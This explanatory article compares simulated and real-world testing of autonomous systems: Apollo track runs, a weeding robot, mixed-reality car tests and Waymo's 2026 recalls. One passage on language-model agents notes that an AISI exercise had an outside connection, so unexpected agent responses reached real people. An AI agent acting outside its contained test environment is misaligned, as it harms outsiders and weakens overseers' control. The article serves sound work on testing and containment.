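*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured how often simulated results carried over to a real car. In the scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

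About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to stage at a test site in Concord, California, using a Lincoln fitted with the Apollo driving software and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, two clearly safe, and three safe but close to unsafe cases.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
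| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. The simulation was clearly good at picking out dangerous cases, since unsafe runs were about nine times as common among the cases it picked as among the others. The 62.5% figure is imprecise because it comes from only eight runs. Even if those runs were independent, the true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

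Despite the higher figure for safe results, a small error rate among them can leave more dangerous cases undetected than the unsafe results identify, because there are so many more safe results. If both shares applied to all the simulated cases, about 16 of the 26 unsafe cases would be dangerous on the track, and so would about 85 of the 1,268 safe ones. The estimate of 85 is probably much too high, since the only unsafe run behind it came from a case chosen for being close to the unsafe ones.

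Repeating the track runs was essential, because a team that staged each unsafe case only once might easily have dismissed a real failure. In five runs of the same case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because somebody had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

The same outcome can also have different causes. Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's records and found that, in the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run of the same case, it detected the pedestrian but switched between giving way and going first. Testers should therefore check that the system failed in the same way as in simulation before treating a track failure as confirmation.

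To measure the remaining gap between simulation and reality, the researchers replayed the timings from several track runs in the simulator, five times each. The simulated and real paths were broadly similar, but at their worst points they differed by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

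Eight people took half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day to complete about 25 runs. Few findings can justify that much staff time, so the quicker steps have to remove most of the false alarms first.

### A weeding robot in virtual and real fields

Fremont and colleagues began with simulated cases and restaged them in the real world. In 2020, *The virtual lands of Oz* compared separate simulated and real-world tests, which also shows what the simulation missed. Oz is a small robot, made by the French company Naïo Technologies, that weeds between rows of vegetables. Naïo tested it in real fields. Researchers at the laboratory LAAS tested the same software in randomly generated virtual fields, without knowing Naïo's results.

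The simulator was crude. It treated the wheels as plain cylinders and ignored friction with the ground, because a more accurate model ran too slowly. The researchers ran 80 virtual missions five times each, and 192 of the 400 runs broke at least one rule, such as the requirement to stay inside the field. Naïo had usually run only one or two virtual missions before going to the field, and had found no problems in them.

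| Fault | Field tests | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| U-turns leave the robot badly placed for the next row | Found | Found |
| Robot steers into crops after losing sight of the row | Found | Found |
| Robot is slow to line up at the start of a row | Found | Found after a change to the check |
| Robot sees one marker stake as two | Found | Missed |
| Robot skids and stops outside the field | Found | Missed |
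| U-turns need more space than the rules allow | Missed | Found |
| Robot stops late after an error | – | False alarm |
| Robot speeds downhill | – | False alarm |

The U-turn fault in the first row caused most of the failures in the field, and Naïo rewrote that part of the software from scratch. The fault lay in how the robot planned its manoeuvres, so it appeared in simulation despite the crude physics. Similarly, in an earlier study of another robot, Mana, only one of 33 navigation bugs needed a highly accurate simulation. The two faults that the Oz simulation missed did depend on physical detail, one on realistic skidding and the other on the flaws in real camera images.

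The new fault was also real. Naïo confirmed that the robot left too little margin when planning U-turns, and changed the conditions of use to allow more space. Nobody had noticed the fault in the field because nobody had measured the turns precisely enough. In two simulated runs, the robot also seemed to miss the end of a row. Naïo later saw this occasionally in real fields but had not found the cause, so it remains unclear whether the simulated and real failures came from the same fault.

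The late stops came from a fault in the scripts that ran the simulation. They looked like a timing fault in the robot because it stopped correctly after some errors and not after others. Repeating the simulation with new seeds could not expose these false alarms, because the same scripts would have kept producing late stops. A second simulator with different scripts probably would not have produced them.

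The slow alignment shows that a simulation can produce a fault without anyone noticing. The researchers had switched off the check on the robot's distance from the vegetables. After hearing about the field results, they wrote a better check, which detected the misalignment and some new forms of it. They recommend recording as much as possible in every trace, so that testers can apply a new check to old runs without simulating them again.

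### Adding real parts in stages

Between a simulator and a track there are tests that mix real and simulated parts. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four kinds of test, using a small-scale car on two indoor tracks with obstacles:

| Test | What the driving software sees | What moves |
|---|---|---|
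| Software in the loop | Simulated images | Simulated car |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated images | Real car |
| Mixed reality | Real images with virtual objects added | Real car |
| Real world | Real images | Real car |

In vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests, motion-capture cameras track the real car and the simulator moves its virtual copy to match. Virtual objects therefore appear in the right place as the car drives, and the car can hit them without damage.

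Each step down the table replaces one simulated part with a real one, which helps testers find the source of a false alarm. If the delivery robot turns back with simulated images but not with real ones, the simulator's images are the likely cause. In the experiments with the small car, differences in the software's visual input affected its behaviour more than differences in how the car moved. Only the mixed-reality tests reproduced the real car's failures. But the obstacles did not react to the car, so the results provide little evidence about behaviour that arises between several moving vehicles.

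The engineers Song and colleagues interviewed also use such stages. They do much of their testing in simulation and add real hardware where communication delays or sensor effects matter. They do not always follow a fixed order, and may go back to simulation when the software changes.

The closest equivalent of a test track for a language-model agent is a copy of its real working environment with no connection to the outside world. AISI's July exercise had such a connection, so unexpected responses reached real people. Anthropic says internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

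Research on the gap between simulation and reality has concentrated on making simulations more realistic. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 76% tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 measured more than one of its aspects, which include what the sensors report, how the vehicle moves, how the driving software behaves and whether the outcome is safe. Most of the studies therefore cannot show how improving one aspect affected the others, and a simulation with better-looking images can still give a wrong pass or failure.

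### Behaviour that reached the road

False confidence is harder to study than false alarms, because nobody has a reason to restage a run that looks fine. It is often discovered only when the system does something wrong in service. Waymo issued two recalls in 2026 for behaviour of this kind, according to reports it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if such flooding was likely. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

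NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, concerns construction zones on freeways. In six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, Waymo cars drove past signs closing the ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June. This recall covered 3,871 systems.

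Waymo's testing before release did not keep this behaviour off the road. Outsiders cannot tell whether its simulations produced the behaviour, because neither report mentions simulation and Waymo's test records are not public. The company might never have simulated these situations, or its simulated cars might have behaved better than the real ones. An automatic check might have passed a car that slowed down for water, or engineers might have seen the behaviour and judged it too rare to matter. Recalls also reveal only the faults that testing let through, so outsiders cannot work out what share of faults it caught.

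The reports suggest what a simulation would have needed to reveal these faults. The car in the flood had detected the water, so a test of its detector alone could have passed. The fault lay in what the car did next, and a check for collisions would not have flagged it. In the Bay Area, the sensible aim of avoiding hazards may have overridden the aim of staying out of closed lanes. If so, the behaviour might count as emergent, and a scenario with cones but no other hazard would not have produced it.

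A company with its own simulator can find out why it missed something by recreating the real event:

| Result of recreating the event | Likely reason for the miss |
|---|---|
| The behaviour appears and the existing check flags it | Nobody had run a similar scenario, or nobody acted on the result |
| The behaviour appears but the existing check passes it | The check was too narrow |
| The behaviour does not appear | The simulation lacks something that mattered |

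Each case needs a different remedy. More runs can help if nobody had tried a similar scenario, but they cannot fix a check that is too narrow or a simulation that leaves out part of the world. Oz's slow alignment belongs in the second row and its double vision in the third.

The events in May also show why engineers should test a repair beyond the situation that prompted it. After its cars ignored ramp signs in Phoenix, Waymo had already changed how they responded to freeway closures. But the Bay Area cars entered construction zones by passing between cones from the next lane. Rerunning the Phoenix events would not have tested for that, but varying the type of closure, the cars' approach and the nearby hazards might have.
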